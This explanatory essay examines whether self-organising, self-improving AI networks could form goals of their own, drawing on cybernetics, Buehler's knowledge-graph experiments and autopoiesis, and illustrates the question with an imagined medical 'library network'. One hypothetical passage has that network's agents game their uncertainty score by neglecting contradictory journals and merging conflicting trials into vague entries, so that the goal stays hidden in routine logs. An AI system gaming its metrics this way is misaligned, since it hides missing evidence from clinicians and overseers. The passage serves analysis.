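# Self-organising, self-improving networks: whether they could have goals of their own, and whether people would notice

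## What a self-organising, self-improving network is

A self-organising, self-improving network is a set of connected computers or programs that arranges itself without a central plan and changes its own structure or methods to perform better by some measure. Engineers have worked on such systems since the 2000s, mostly to keep computer networks running once they grow too large for people to manage by hand. More recently, researchers have built small versions from large language models, the programs behind chatbots. These versions extend a body of written knowledge by generating their own next questions. Whether such a network could have goals of its own, and whether people would notice, depends a good deal on what these terms mean.

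Self-organisation is order that arises from interactions between a system's parts, without a central plan. A footpath across a park lawn can form this way. The first walkers flatten some grass, later walkers prefer the flattened strip, and after a month a bare track runs from the gate to the bus stop.

A system improves itself when it changes its own structure, code or methods so that it performs better by some measure. A restaurant kitchen does this if the staff time their orders and rearrange the stations every week until the food comes out faster. An AI coding agent does it if it rewrites its own program and keeps whichever version passes more tests. Someone or something has to choose the measure, and the choice matters because a kitchen that measures only speed may end up serving worse food. The footpath has no measure of performance, so it organises itself without improving itself.

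A complex adaptive system consists of many parts that adjust to one another and to their surroundings, so that the whole changes with experience. In a city's food market, for example, traders watch prices, customers and each other, and the supply of bread follows demand without central planning. *Open Ended Intelligence* (Weinbaum and Veitas, 2015) uses the term for a distributed, self-organising network of interacting elements, which covers brains and the internet as well as markets.

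Weak emergence is behaviour of a whole that follows from its parts but is unexpected given the rules they follow. An example is a motorway traffic jam with no obvious cause. Each driver brakes when the car in front gets too close, and this can create a block of stationary traffic that moves backwards along the road. A simulation of the drivers reproduces the jam, which shows that it follows from their behaviour, but someone who had read only the braking rule would not have predicted it.

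### The library network

An imagined example, the library network, helps to keep these ideas apart. In it, a group of hospitals and universities connects its servers and runs AI agents on them. An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools over many steps to complete a task. The agents maintain a shared map of medical findings in the form of a knowledge graph, in which each node is a thing (a disease, a drug, a gene) and each link is a finding about two of them, such as "drug A thins the blood". Software scores the uncertainty of each region of the map, from low where the findings are 99% likely to be right to high where most are about as likely to be wrong as right. Agents go to the regions where they expect the largest fall in uncertainty, which information theorists call information gain. There they read papers, compare trials and perhaps request an experiment. After each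 finding, the network rebuilds the links around it and moves agents and computing power to the next gap in the updated map.

The library network might fill gaps like one that a person once filled by hand. Buehler (2025), in *Agentic Deep Graph Reasoning Yields Self-Organizing Knowledge Networks*, describes how the information scientist Don Swanson connected dietary fish oil with Raynaud's disease, a disorder of the circulation in the fingers and toes. The research on the oil and the research on the disease were already public but had no direct connection, and Swanson linked them through concepts that appeared in both. The network would look for such links continuously across all of medicine.

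Much of this exists in separate pieces. *Agents-K1* (2026) describes a map of this kind, a knowledge graph of 2.46 million scientific papers built for AI agents to search. Access to it raised the language model GPT-5.2's accuracy on a benchmark of research questions from 25.2% to 39.4%, and Gemini 3's from 7.9% to 24.6%, though both models still got most of the questions wrong. Buehler's example of the score is Knowledge Vault, an earlier project that collected about 300 million candidate facts from the web and gave each a calibrated probability of being correct.

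Agents that look for gaps also exist. The explorer agent in *SearchArt* (2026) starts from a single entry, searches the web for information its graph lacks, adds the relations it extracts, finds where the graph is still incomplete and searches again. This gap-filling served a purpose its developers had already chosen, which was to produce raw material for training tasks. In medicine, *Learning Scientific Trajectories to Predict Future Biomedical Discoveries* (2026) cites the Virtual Lab, a team of AI agents that designed new nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against the virus that causes COVID-19, and two multi-agent research systems that *Nature* published in May 2026. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) lists a 2026 preprint on agent teams that organise themselves for long experiments.

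The self-management comes from an older line of engineering, known as autonomic or organic computing. Esterle and Brown (2020) argue in *I Think Therefore You Are* that central control stops being feasible as devices multiply, and that in a fast-moving situation a device may not be able to wait for an answer from the centre. Bellman, Botev and colleagues (2018), in *Self-improving System Integration*, set out a blueprint for such networks, with uses including traffic control, power grids and data centres. Each element observes its own state and its neighbours' influence on it. When it detects a knowledge gap, meaning a set of possible situations that its knowledge covers badly or not at all, it consults outside sources, interpolates from what it has, or requests help from other elements. The library network works mainly in this way. The blueprint also includes a higher-level supervisor that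 can change each element's goals.

No system yet combines one live map of all of medicine, a trustworthy score for every region of that map, and agents with standing permission to rearrange both the map and the machines it runs on, for years and across many owners.

### Buehler's knowledge graphs

The closest real system is much smaller and never leaves the computer. Markus Buehler, a materials scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, connected a language model to a knowledge graph and let the two run in a loop for several days on a single graphics processor. The model had prior training on about 1,000 papers on biological and bio-inspired materials, and it could write out its reasoning in the form of a small graph. One round goes like this:

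1. The program sends the model a prompt. In the first round Buehler supplied it: "Discuss an interesting idea in bio-inspired materials science."
2. The model writes its reasoning, including a small graph of the concepts involved.
3. On a further instruction, a model converts that graph into a format that software can read. Nodes stand for materials, properties and scientific ideas; links carry labels such as HAS, INFLUENCES or SIMILAR-TO.
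4. The program merges the small graph into the large one. In symbols, G ← G ∪ Gᵢ, where G is the large graph and Gᵢ the output of round i. The merge adds whatever is new and skips exact repeats. It deletes nothing.
5. The program returns the newest concepts and links to the model with an instruction to write a "creative follow-up question" about "a totally new concept", using at least one of the listed keywords. That question is the next prompt.

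After about 1,000 rounds, the graph had 3,835 concepts and 11,910 links. Buehler restricted a second run to impact-resistant materials, and its graph had 2,180 concepts and 6,290 links after about 500 rounds.

The graph's structure changed as it grew. It formed clusters of related concepts within the first few rounds and kept them. The typical distance between two concepts settled at about five links. The most interesting change concerned the concepts that hold the graph together, which Buehler tracked with a standard quantity called betweenness. For a concept v it is

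C(v) = Σ σₛₜ(v) / σₛₜ,

where σₛₜ is the number of shortest routes between two other concepts s and t, σₛₜ(v) is the number of those routes that run through v, and the sum covers all such pairs. On a scale from 0 to 1, a value near 1 means that almost every route passes through v. In the earliest rounds one concept reached about 0.7. After round 500 the highest value drifted down to about 0.2, so that no single concept held the graph together any longer.

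The topics also drifted from the opening prompt about bio-inspired materials. The graph developed major hubs for "Artificial Intelligence (AI)" and "Knowledge Graphs", while "Urban Ecosystems" stayed marginal for a long time and then gained many links quite suddenly, though the instructions don't mention cities. This is a fair example of weak emergence, because the follow-up rule explains why the topics drift, but nobody could have predicted these particular hubs from it.

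Some of the other findings are less surprising than they look. Buehler stresses that the graph's growth never levelled off, but the instruction is to add a new concept every round and the merge never removes one, so steady growth is close to guaranteed. Part of the decentralisation also follows from arithmetic. In a connected network of n nodes with an average distance of L links, the mean betweenness equals (L − 1)/(n − 2). If L stays near five while n climbs into the thousands, the mean has to fall towards zero whatever the new concepts are. The fall in the maximum betweenness doesn't follow from the formula, so it is better evidence of decentralisation. Buehler also calls the final network resilient, but removing any one of more than 800 concepts, over a fifth of the total, would disconnect part of the graph.

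A larger problem for anyone who wants a library network is that the loop's only source is the model's own text. No step retrieves a paper or checks a claim against an experiment, and Buehler names the use of experimental data as future work. The graph therefore records what this model produces when a program prompts it a thousand times, and measures of the graph's shape can't distinguish true links from merely plausible ones. They also miss simple errors, such as "Pollution Mitigation" appearing twice on one path under two spellings. The program bases each new question on the most recent concepts and doesn't use a measure of uncertainty to find the weakest parts of the graph.

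The system does organise itself, but it is doubtful that it improved itself. The loop contains no step that retrains the model. Buehler did compare two answers to one design question, and the answer written with the help of the graph scored higher on every criterion than the one written without it. One of the criteria was how well the answer used the graph, so the comparison is weak evidence of self-improvement.

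Buehler concludes that "complex knowledge structures can self-organize without explicit goal-setting". This holds for the shape of the graph, since no one specified the hubs, the clusters or the distances. It holds much less well for the direction of the process, because people chose the model, its training papers, the opening prompt, the merge rule and the number of rounds. They also wrote the sentence that told the model to pursue something totally new each time, which looks very much like a goal.

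Later work has extended the approach, but people still set it up. In *Self-Organizing Graph Reasoning Evolves into a Critical State for Continuous Discovery*, Buehler (2025) reported that a stable 12% of links were "surprising", in that they joined concepts far apart in meaning. That distance doesn't show that the links are true. Buehler published a version of the original study in the *Journal of Materials Research* in July 2025. Its abstract is slightly more modest than the preprint's, with "knowledge synthesis" in place of "genuinely novel" synthesis.

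*GraphAgents* (Stewart, Hage and colleagues, February 2026) replaced the single model with several agents, using large knowledge graphs to guide them through problems in materials design. *Graph-Native Reinforcement Learning Enables Traceable Scientific Hypothesis Generation through Conceptual Recombination* (Pal, Sourav and colleagues, July 2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better outputs, to train models to explore mechanisms, build a graph, extract patterns from it and then propose a hypothesis. It reports reasoning that is easier to trace and more varied in content. *Rethinking Scientific Discovery in the Agentic Era* (2026) lists another 2026 paper, co-written by Buehler, on autonomous agents that coordinate their discoveries by exchanging artefacts. This work is moving towards more agents and more training, which brings it closer to the library network, but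 the researchers still set the aim of finding better materials.

### Three separate questions

People discussing such networks often confuse three questions: whether the network has a goal, whether people gave it that goal, and whether people can see it. Someone who notices an odd pattern in a network may conclude that it has a will of its own without first asking whether it has any goal at all. Someone else may reason that the system can have only the goals of the people who wrote its instructions, but knowing who wrote the instructions doesn't settle where the behaviour leads.

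On a common working definition, a system is goal-directed to the degree that we can predict its behaviour well by assuming it pursues a goal. The three questions concern what the network does, where its direction came from and what observers can find out, so none of them requires the network to be conscious. When Esterle and Brown call a machine "self-aware", they mean only that it models its own resources, abilities, goals and interactions, which in the simplest case means tracking a battery level.

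The answers are easy for Buehler's loop. We can predict what it does by supposing that it seeks new concepts, and people gave it that direction in a prompt that anyone can read. The library network might start the same way, with "reduce the total uncertainty of the map" written in a file that every member hospital can open.

Suppose that after a year the map has a huge hub around heart disease. This can happen without the network favouring cardiology, because heart disease has a vast literature and new findings tend to attach to whatever already has many links. If the operators thin out the hub and the network does nothing to restore it beyond filing new papers as they arrive, then supposing a preference for cardiology doesn't help us predict anything more. In that case the hub doesn't reflect a goal, so the question of who supplied one doesn't arise.

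A network's goals can come partly from its designers and partly from the network itself. Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013), in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, built a prototype that adds and deletes its own components as it runs and generates its own sub-goals, while its designers set the top-level goals. They also barred the system from rewriting the part that manages its motivations, because doing so might let it escape the limits they had set. A library network built this way could form a sub-goal that no person ever stated, such as collecting every trial of a certain drug, and still be doing what people built it for. When a network has several owners, a goal may also come from only one of them. One hospital might quietly add a rule that gives its own trials extra weight, creating a goal that the other members neither chose nor know about.

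Intelligence is usually defined as the ability to achieve goals in many environments. Weinbaum and Veitas object that this definition takes the goals as given and leaves out how they form. They argue that when several agents meet without knowing one another's goals, goals can take shape and settle as the agents interact. Their argument is philosophical rather than experimental, but goals might form this way in the library network.

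Suppose the network scores a region of its map as uncertain when the studies in it contradict each other. Some agents learn that searching certain journals turns up contradictions and raises the score, so they search there less, and other agents copy the routes that seem to work. The operators notice the neglected journals and put them back on the list. The agents then begin to merge conflicting results into a single vague entry, which has the same effect on the score. "Keep contradictions off the map" now predicts the network's behaviour better than "reduce uncertainty about medicine" does. No one gave the network that goal, and no one can see it in the logs, where each search and merge looks routine. Then a cardiologist can't find a trial she ran herself and starts to ask what else is missing. Her questions begin to reveal the goal, although nothing inside the network has changed.

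## The view that self-regulation is already a kind of purpose

One way to find out whether the library network has a purpose is to push it off course and watch what it does. On a view that goes back to the 1940s, the network has a purpose if it measures its distance from some state and acts to reduce that distance, whether an engineer, a committee of hospitals or nobody chose that state. The view comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its main advantage is that an observer can apply it without knowing a system's history or whether it has an inner life.

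### Purpose as the correction of error

The idea grew out of wartime work by the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow, who tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. As Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of systems that reduce the gap between how things are and a goal.

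With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the two men turned this into a definition. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defines behaviour as any change in an object that an outsider can detect. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy, and passive if the energy comes from outside, like that of a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, which the paper defines as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event.

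They admit that "may be interpreted" is vague, and they make it more precise with negative feedback, the correction of behaviour by its distance from a target state. If x is the present state and g the goal, the error is e = g − x, and the system acts to shrink e. A thermostat set to 20 °C in a room at 17 °C has an error of three degrees, so it runs the heater until the room reaches 20 °C and the error is zero.

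The definition leaves out many machines that people built for a purpose. A clock runs in an orderly way, but its movement doesn't tend towards any final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but it can also be fired at random. A roulette wheel is designed to have no aim. A torpedo that steers by signals from its target qualifies. A snake's strike at a frog is a borderline case, because the snake sees the frog beforehand but strikes too fast to correct its course on the way. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserve the word "teleological" for behaviour that is controlled by the error while it is still going on.

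The definition also helps to explain how purposeful movement goes wrong. A badly adjusted machine that chases a moving light can overshoot, overcorrect and swing in wider and wider arcs until it misses. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, have a very similar problem when they lift a glass of water to drink: the hand swings further as the glass gets closer to the mouth, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested from this likeness that the cerebellum's main job is to control the feedback in purposeful movement, which they could do only because they were describing machines and people in the same terms.

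Many scientists had distrusted talk of purposes because it seemed to make the future cause the present. Negative feedback removes this worry, since the torpedo's present error is what causes it to turn. In *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, Yin says that researchers in psychology and neuroscience still treat behaviour as a chain running from stimulus to response. He argues that this picture doesn't apply to systems with negative feedback, and that organisms are collections of such systems.

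### Ashby's homeostat

The library network can correct its own wiring, whereas a torpedo can correct only its course. A closer comparison is therefore the homeostat, a machine that the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built to test how an animal might come to behave in ways that suit its surroundings. *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) describes its construction in detail.

The homeostat has four units, each with a magnet on top that can swing to either side of a central position. Each unit sends the other three a current in proportion to how far its magnet has swung, and the currents that arrive push its own magnet. If xⱼ is the deviation of magnet j, the push on magnet i is roughly

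Fᵢ ∝ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ,

where aᵢⱼ is the strength and direction of the connection from unit j to unit i. Moving one magnet therefore moves the others, which changes the currents, which moves the first magnet again.

With some settings of the connections, all four magnets settle in the centre, and if someone pushes one aside, the group brings it back. With other settings, they swing outwards faster and faster.

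Ashby gave each magnet a permitted range of about 45 degrees on either side. When a magnet goes past this limit, a relay starts a stepping switch, which replaces some of that unit's connections with new ones. Ashby took the values from a published table of random numbers, so the new connections are no more likely to help than to do harm. If the magnet stays out of range, the switch steps again. Once every magnet is back in range, the switching stops and the machine keeps its current connections. Each of the four switches has 25 positions, which makes 25⁴ = 390,625 possible combinations.

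In one test, Ashby connected a single unit to itself and reversed the connection by hand, so that every correction made the error worse. The magnet ran past its limit, the switch stepped once, and the new setting happened to work. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth brought the magnet back. He compares this with an aircraft's autopilot. If a mechanic connects an ordinary one to the wing controls the wrong way round, it will increase every roll until the plane crashes. A homeostat would also increase the roll at first, but as the roll grew it would change its connections until one set levelled the plane.

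This is the strongest support so far for saying that a self-regulating system can have a purpose of its own. Ashby set the permitted range and supplied the random numbers, but he didn't choose the machine's final connections and couldn't have predicted them. The machine found its own way to keep the magnets within 45 degrees, though that goal still came from Ashby.

The homeostat also has a serious practical weakness, which is that its search can take too long. *Design for a Brain* points out that the designer has to specify very little. A system of a thousand variables needs only about six items, where an ordinary one needs at least a thousand correct adjustments. But if each part has an even chance of landing on a good setting, and all the parts have to be right at once, four parts need 16 tries on average, twenty need about a million, and the search with a thousand would never finish.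 A library network with thousands of servers couldn't rewire itself like this unless it could adjust one section at a time.

Ten years later, in *Principles of the self-organizing system*, Ashby (1962) argued that no organisation is good in itself, because one that works in one environment can be harmful in another. Even memory is useful only where the future resembles the past. In his example, a sewer rat is normally wary of strange food and takes only a little. If a pest controller leaves wholesome food in the same place for three days and poison on the fourth, a rat that remembers the food will trust it, eat its fill and die. A rat with no memory would stay wary and live. Similarly, rewiring can make the library network better at its task one year and worse the next, for instance if journals start to publish large numbers of fabricated trials.

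In the same paper, Ashby argues that no machine can, strictly speaking, organise itself. He uses "organisation" to mean the rule that takes a system's present state to its next one. Cosma Shalizi's notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* summarises the argument. If the rule seems to change with the system's state, the real rule is a larger one that includes those changes and hasn't itself changed. If an outside input changes the rule, the system isn't organising itself. *More on self-organisation varieties* quotes Ashby's conclusion that a machine can appear to organise itself only when another machine is coupled to it.

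Shalizi doubts that most people mean this by self-organisation, and this report uses the term differently, for order that arises without a central plan. Still, the argument is a useful reminder to look for the other machine. In the homeostat, it is the relay and the stepping switch. In the library network, it would be the software that scores uncertainty and determines when a region of the map needs rebuilding. Whoever can change that software can change what the whole network corrects towards.

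### Goals as attractors

Ashby also made a much broader claim, quoted by the Principia Cybernetica Web, that every machine performs an act of selection as it goes to equilibrium, because it starts from any of many states and ends in one of a few. Shalizi objects that some chaotic systems never settle but wander through nearly all the states open to them, and suggests restating Ashby's results in terms of attractors. An attractor is a state or set of states to which a system returns from many starting points, which together make up the attractor's basin.

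Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, bases a definition of goals on this idea. He starts from the signs earlier writers used to recognise goal-directed behaviour: reaching the same end from different starting points and by different routes, persisting despite interference, coordinating several parts, and correcting deviations through negative feedback. He argues that all of these follow if a goal is a far-from-equilibrium attractor.

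"Far from equilibrium" means that the state lasts only while energy or matter keeps flowing through the system. A living person's temperature returns to about 37 °C after a cold swim or a hot bath, and the body uses energy from food to keep it there. A dead body's temperature also moves towards a fixed value, that of the room, but it stays there without any energy flow, so only the living body's temperature is a goal in Heylighen's sense.

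His definition also limits how much disturbance a goal can survive. A system in state x that receives a push δ will recover if x + δ is still inside the basin; otherwise it will go somewhere else, perhaps to a different attractor. For example, someone who falls through the ice can get so cold that they stop shivering, and then their body no longer corrects the drop in temperature. An observer who wants to know the library network's goals should therefore try pushes of different sizes, since the network may restore a state after a small push but not after a large one.

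On this account, goals can arise without a designer. Heylighen argues that resilient attractors tend to form by themselves in complex networks of chemical reactions. He treats the self-maintaining results as an abstract model of the first goal-directed systems, and so of the origin of life. His research group in Brussels, CLEA, writes in *The Origins of Goal-directedness (ORIGO)* that a successful model would suggest that goals organise themselves out of any sufficiently rich set of interactions, including informational and social ones. That would cover the library network and also the global brain, a hypothetical worldwide network of people and machines that processes information as one system. But the group was still refining its models when it wrote this.

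### Networks that learn from their own habits

A system that falls into the nearest attractor may end up in a poor one. The homeostat has this fault because it keeps the first connections that work, even if better ones exist. *Global Adaptation in Networks of Selfish Components* (Watson, Mills and Buckley, 2011) shows how a network can do better even though each part follows only a local rule.

Each part i has a state sᵢ, which is either +1 or −1. Each pair of parts has a link wᵢⱼ, which is positive if the two do better in the same state and negative if they do better in opposite ones. The parts take turns to update:

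sᵢ ← sign(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ).

Each part adds up the influence of its neighbours and takes the state that best matches the sum. If each link is equally strong in both directions, every change raises the total for the whole network, U = Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ, taken over all pairs. The updates stop when no part can raise U by changing alone. U is then often much lower than the highest value possible, because raising it further would require several parts to change together.

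Watson and colleagues then let the links change too, but very slowly:

wᵢⱼ ← wᵢⱼ + δ sᵢ sⱼ,

where δ is a small positive number. Two parts that are in the same state become slightly more inclined to agree in future, and two in opposite states slightly more inclined to differ. Neuroscientists call this Hebbian learning. Each part is still serving only itself, since the change makes its current state suit it a little better. Every so often something scrambles the states, and the network has to settle again from a new starting point with its slightly altered links.

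An invented example shows why this helps. Six hospitals in the library network, three in the north and three in the south, each have to choose between two formats for patient records. Links within a region have a strength of 1, because neighbours share patients every day, and links between the regions have a strength of 0.1. If all six choose the same format, U is 6.9. If the north settles on one format and the south on the other, U is only 5.1, but no hospital will switch alone, because it would then match three weakly linked hospitals instead of two strongly linked ones.

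Suppose the hospitals start from coin flips and update one at a time in random order. When a hospital's two neighbours disagree with each other, its weak links to the other region determine its choice, which makes full agreement more likely. Seven runs in eight end in full agreement, and one in eight ends in the split. Now add learning after each run, with δ = 0.01. A link within a region gains 0.01 every time. A link between regions gains 0.01 in seven runs out of eight and loses 0.01 in the other, so it gains 0.0075 on average. After about 680 runs, the links between regions are strong enough that a split can't last, and every run from then on ends in agreement, even though no hospital was trying to bring this about.

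The effect is more impressive in large networks. Watson, Buckley and Mills (2011), in *Optimisation in ‘Self-modelling’ Complex Adaptive Systems*, describe the altered links as a memory of the network's own attractors and demonstrate the gain on problems equivalent to colouring a map and dividing up tasks. The network can reach better states than any it has visited, because the links combine partial solutions from many earlier runs.

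The method works only if the links change slowly enough to average over many resting states; otherwise the network locks in the first one it finds. Something also has to scramble the network repeatedly. Finally, the method relies on good resting states being easier to reach than bad ones, which is common in such networks but not guaranteed.

There is also a drawback that affects whose goal the network ends up with. In the example, a link between two regions starts at 0.1 and has grown to about 5.2 by the time the split disappears. Almost all of its strength then comes from the network's history rather than the hospitals' original needs. The result here is still the best one by the original links, but neither rule checks this. If the hospitals' needs changed, the network would keep producing the old agreement for a long time.

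### Sorting numbers

Ashby and Watson wrote rules whose results a patient reader could work out. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) make the bolder claim that even code every computer science student knows can have abilities nobody put there. Morphogenesis is the process by which an embryo takes shape, and the embryo's cells can put organs in the right order even from very abnormal starting positions. The study models this as sorting whole numbers, because a sorting program is too short for hidden complexity to explain the results.

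An ordinary sorting program uses one controller to move all the numbers and is designed as if every move will succeed. Zhang and colleagues changed both features. Each number followed its own copy of the sorting rule, using only information about its surroundings, and some numbers were defective and failed to move. The arrays coped with these defects better than the usual centrally controlled versions did. To get around a defect, they sometimes became less orderly before becoming more so, and in some versions this happened more often when more numbers were defective. When the researchers gave half the numbers one sorting rule and half another, numbers with the same rule bunched together during the sort, although no line of code refers to a neighbour's rule.

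These are good examples of weak emergence, but a sceptic has a fairly strong case against reading purpose into them. The temporary loss of order that looks like patience can arise from the simplest sorting rule, "swap two neighbours if they are the wrong way round", even with no defect to get past. In the array 3, 4, 1, 2, two of the three neighbouring pairs are in order. Swapping the 4 and the 1 gives 3, 1, 4, 2, where only one pair is, so by this measure the array has become less ordered. But if one counts every pair of numbers in the wrong order, whether or not they are neighbours, the total falls from four to three, and each further swap lowers it by one until it reaches zero. Whether there was a setback therefore depends on how the observer measures progress.

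The bunching has a similar problem, because two rules can move their numbers at different speeds, and that alone could bring numbers of one kind together partway through. When every number is different, the bunches break up as the numbers reach their final places, and the array does nothing to preserve the bunches. By the feedback test, the array corrects itself towards numerical order, which a programmer built in, but has no goal of keeping numbers of one kind together. The study shows that people can miss a good deal in a program of a few lines, but not that the program had a purpose they missed.

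### Whether the definition is too generous

The British management theorist Stafford Beer stated the most extreme form of the behavioural view: "the purpose of a system is what it does". He wanted to correct managers who described an organisation by its good intentions and ignored its results. Taken literally, though, his dictum makes every effect a purpose, so one purpose of the library network's servers would be to heat their room. Under the narrower feedback test, the heat is only a side effect, because the servers don't work harder when someone opens a window and the room cools.

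The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the 1943 definition far too loose. He criticised it in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), and Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* that he objected to almost everything in their 1943 paper. Taylor rejected their way of distinguishing purposeful behaviour from other behaviour, their definition of behaviour, their use of "correlation" and their idea that a system reaches a final condition.

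The usual illustration of this kind of objection is a ball in a bowl. Wherever the ball starts and however it is pushed, it rolls back and settles at the bottom after a few swings, unless it goes over the rim. The force on it is about −kx, where x is its displacement from the bottom, so the force always acts towards the bottom and is greater the farther away the ball is. A thermostat's correction has the same form. If the thermostat has a purpose, it seems that the ball must have one too, and then almost everything does.

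The 1943 paper already excludes the ball. Only active behaviour can be purposeful, and the ball's behaviour is passive because the energy for its return comes from whoever pushed it up the side. This reasoning does not exclude a door on a spring. Opening the door stores energy in the spring, which later supplies it to close the door, so the closing seems to count as active. The spring also pulls harder the further the door is from shut.

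Heylighen's definition also excludes the door, since a closed door is at equilibrium and needs no energy to stay closed. But it may include a candle flame, which lasts only while wax and air flow through it and regains its shape after a draught. Some people will accept that a flame has a very simple goal, but most won't, and they will still find the definition too broad.

A better reply is that a thermostat can be wrong.

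A thermostat will turn off the heater in a freezing room if someone holds a lit match under its sensor. It acts on a signal about the temperature, and the signal can be false. The ball, the door and the flame can't go wrong in this way, because their state affects what they do directly, without a signal. The thermostat's reliance on a signal fits the 1943 paper's requirement of signals from the goal, and it gives a reason to call the thermostat's behaviour a success or a failure.

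Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, also want an account of goals that allows for error, but they require the system to maintain itself, so that it has something at stake in getting things right. They treat goals as temporary attractors that belong to such a system. A thermostat doesn't qualify, because it does nothing to keep itself in existence. CLEA's *A Research Story*, by contrast, counts thermostats as goal-directed systems, along with hearts and immune cells.

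| System | Returns after a push | Needs a steady supply of energy | Acts on a signal that can be false | Changes its own connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | Yes | No | No | No |
| Candle flame | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Thermostat and heater | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Homeostat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Library network | Yes, if it works as planned | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Rosenblueth and Wiener also defended their approach with the example of a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if sensors and controls were steering instead of a human being. Taylor answered that people don't have to watch their own behaviour to find out what they are trying to do, so a purpose can't simply be a pattern in behaviour. He seems to be right about human purposes. But the man has to jump out of the way whether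 a person or a machine is steering, and people who deal with the library network will likewise mostly have to respond to what it does, whether or not it has purposes like theirs.

The definition also has trouble with searches for things that don't exist. A historian may spend years looking for a letter that nobody ever wrote. Her search has a purpose, though no signal can reach her from the letter. The natural fix is to say that the error signal comes from her own record of where she has looked and what she still expects to find. This saves the definition, but it places the goal in her picture of the world instead of in the world itself.

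### The purpose of the library network

Under a definition based on prediction, such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, Buehler's loop would have the goal of finding new concepts. Under the 1943 definition, which requires feedback, it has no goal, and in this respect it is more like the clock than the torpedo. The program never measures how new a concept is or how far it still has to go, and if someone deleted half the graph, it would carry on from whatever was left.

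The library network measures its error as an uncertainty score. If a large trial contradicts an accepted treatment, uncertainty in that region jumps and the network sends agents there until the uncertainty falls. The network may never reach its final condition, because new research will always arrive, but neither does a thermostat in a draughty house. The network has a purpose in the cybernetic sense, and would have the same one if the scoring rule had come about by accident.

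That purpose is to lower the score, which isn't quite the same as learning more about medicine. Like the historian, the network corrects itself using its own record, and like the homeostat, it may keep the first arrangement that brings the numbers into range. The cybernetic account therefore predicts failures like the vague merged entries without assuming that the network wants to deceive anyone.

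This is still a weak sense of purpose. Ashby expected any deterministic system to develop its "own sort of life and intelligence, possibly in the zero degree", and Rosenblueth and colleagues also allowed for simpler and more complex kinds of purposeful behaviour. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to without predicting anything. A cat that runs to where a mouse will be makes a first-order prediction, because it foresees one path. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes a second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. The library network would count as predictive, since it estimates what each search will yield before it sends an agent. But nothing in the definition requires it to keep its goal. If the operators replaced the uncertainty score with a count of papers from one hospital, the same agents would immediately start working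 on that instead.

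## The view that such a network remains a tool

Some philosophers of biology would say that only a system that keeps itself in existence has goals of its own. On this view, a network of servers has only its users' goals, which is why the operators can replace the library network's goal so easily. Nobody can replace a bacterium's goal in this way. Moving its food changes where it swims, but it still rebuilds itself from whatever it takes in, and it dies if it fails to.

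Some engineers also argue that advanced AI could remain a tool, because people could design a system that does all the useful work, even research on better AI, without any goals of its own. Unlike the philosophical argument, which is about what a server network is, this one depends on what people choose to build, so either could be right without the other.

### Systems that make themselves

In the 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the word "autopoiesis", or self-production, for the way a living thing continuously makes and assembles its own parts. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) explains the idea with a single cell. The cell's metabolism makes proteins and fats. The proteins work only after they fold into the right shape, which requires the right chemical conditions inside the cell. The cell maintains those conditions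 by moving nutrients in and waste out through its membrane, which its metabolism also made.

The philosophers Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, whose account Jaeger follows, call this circle organisational closure. For them, a constraint is anything that channels a process, such as a membrane that holds chemicals in or an enzyme that speeds up one reaction. A system has closure if each of its constraints depends on at least one other and helps to produce at least one other. To stay alive, an organism also has to act on its surroundings, as a bacterium does when it swims towards sugar. An organism's main goal, which nobody gave it, is to go on existing.

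This account excludes the candle flame, which was a problem for Heylighen's definition of goals, because a flame doesn't make its own wick.

Its defenders also have to explain why the bacterium's goal is its own and the library network's is borrowed, when evolution gave the bacterium its attraction to sugar much as programmers gave the network its uncertainty score. Their answer is that the bacterium has something to lose. It dies if it mistakes a poison for food, whereas a failed search wastes the hospitals' time and money without harming the software. Jaeger adds that people can store, erase and reload an algorithm as often as they like without affecting how it performs. Storage alone doesn't separate software from living things, since clinics can freeze a human embryo for years and thaw it alive. But a thawed embryo has to start rebuilding itself again or die, which isn't true of a reloaded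 program.

Jaeger also argues that algorithms operate in a "small world", where someone has already defined every variable and every problem. Organisms live in a large one, where they first have to work out what matters. If the library network's format has no field for whether patients can afford a drug, the network can't discover that a treatment fails because of its price. This part of the argument has held up less well, because AI agents now routinely turn vague requests into workable plans. Jaeger would probably reply that people had already defined the variables and problems in the text the models learned from.

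Jaeger's argument also covers networks that rewrite themselves. He accepts that a program can imitate self-production, and that some programs can change their own rules as they run. But he argues that any such imitation would be incomplete, and that the program would still run on hardware it didn't make. To set its own goals, it would at least have to generate that hardware to its own specifications. The library network can move its agents to a new server, but it can't make a chip, and a technician still has to replace failed disks. By Jaeger's standard, it therefore has no goals of its own.

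### Dangerous machines that aren't clever

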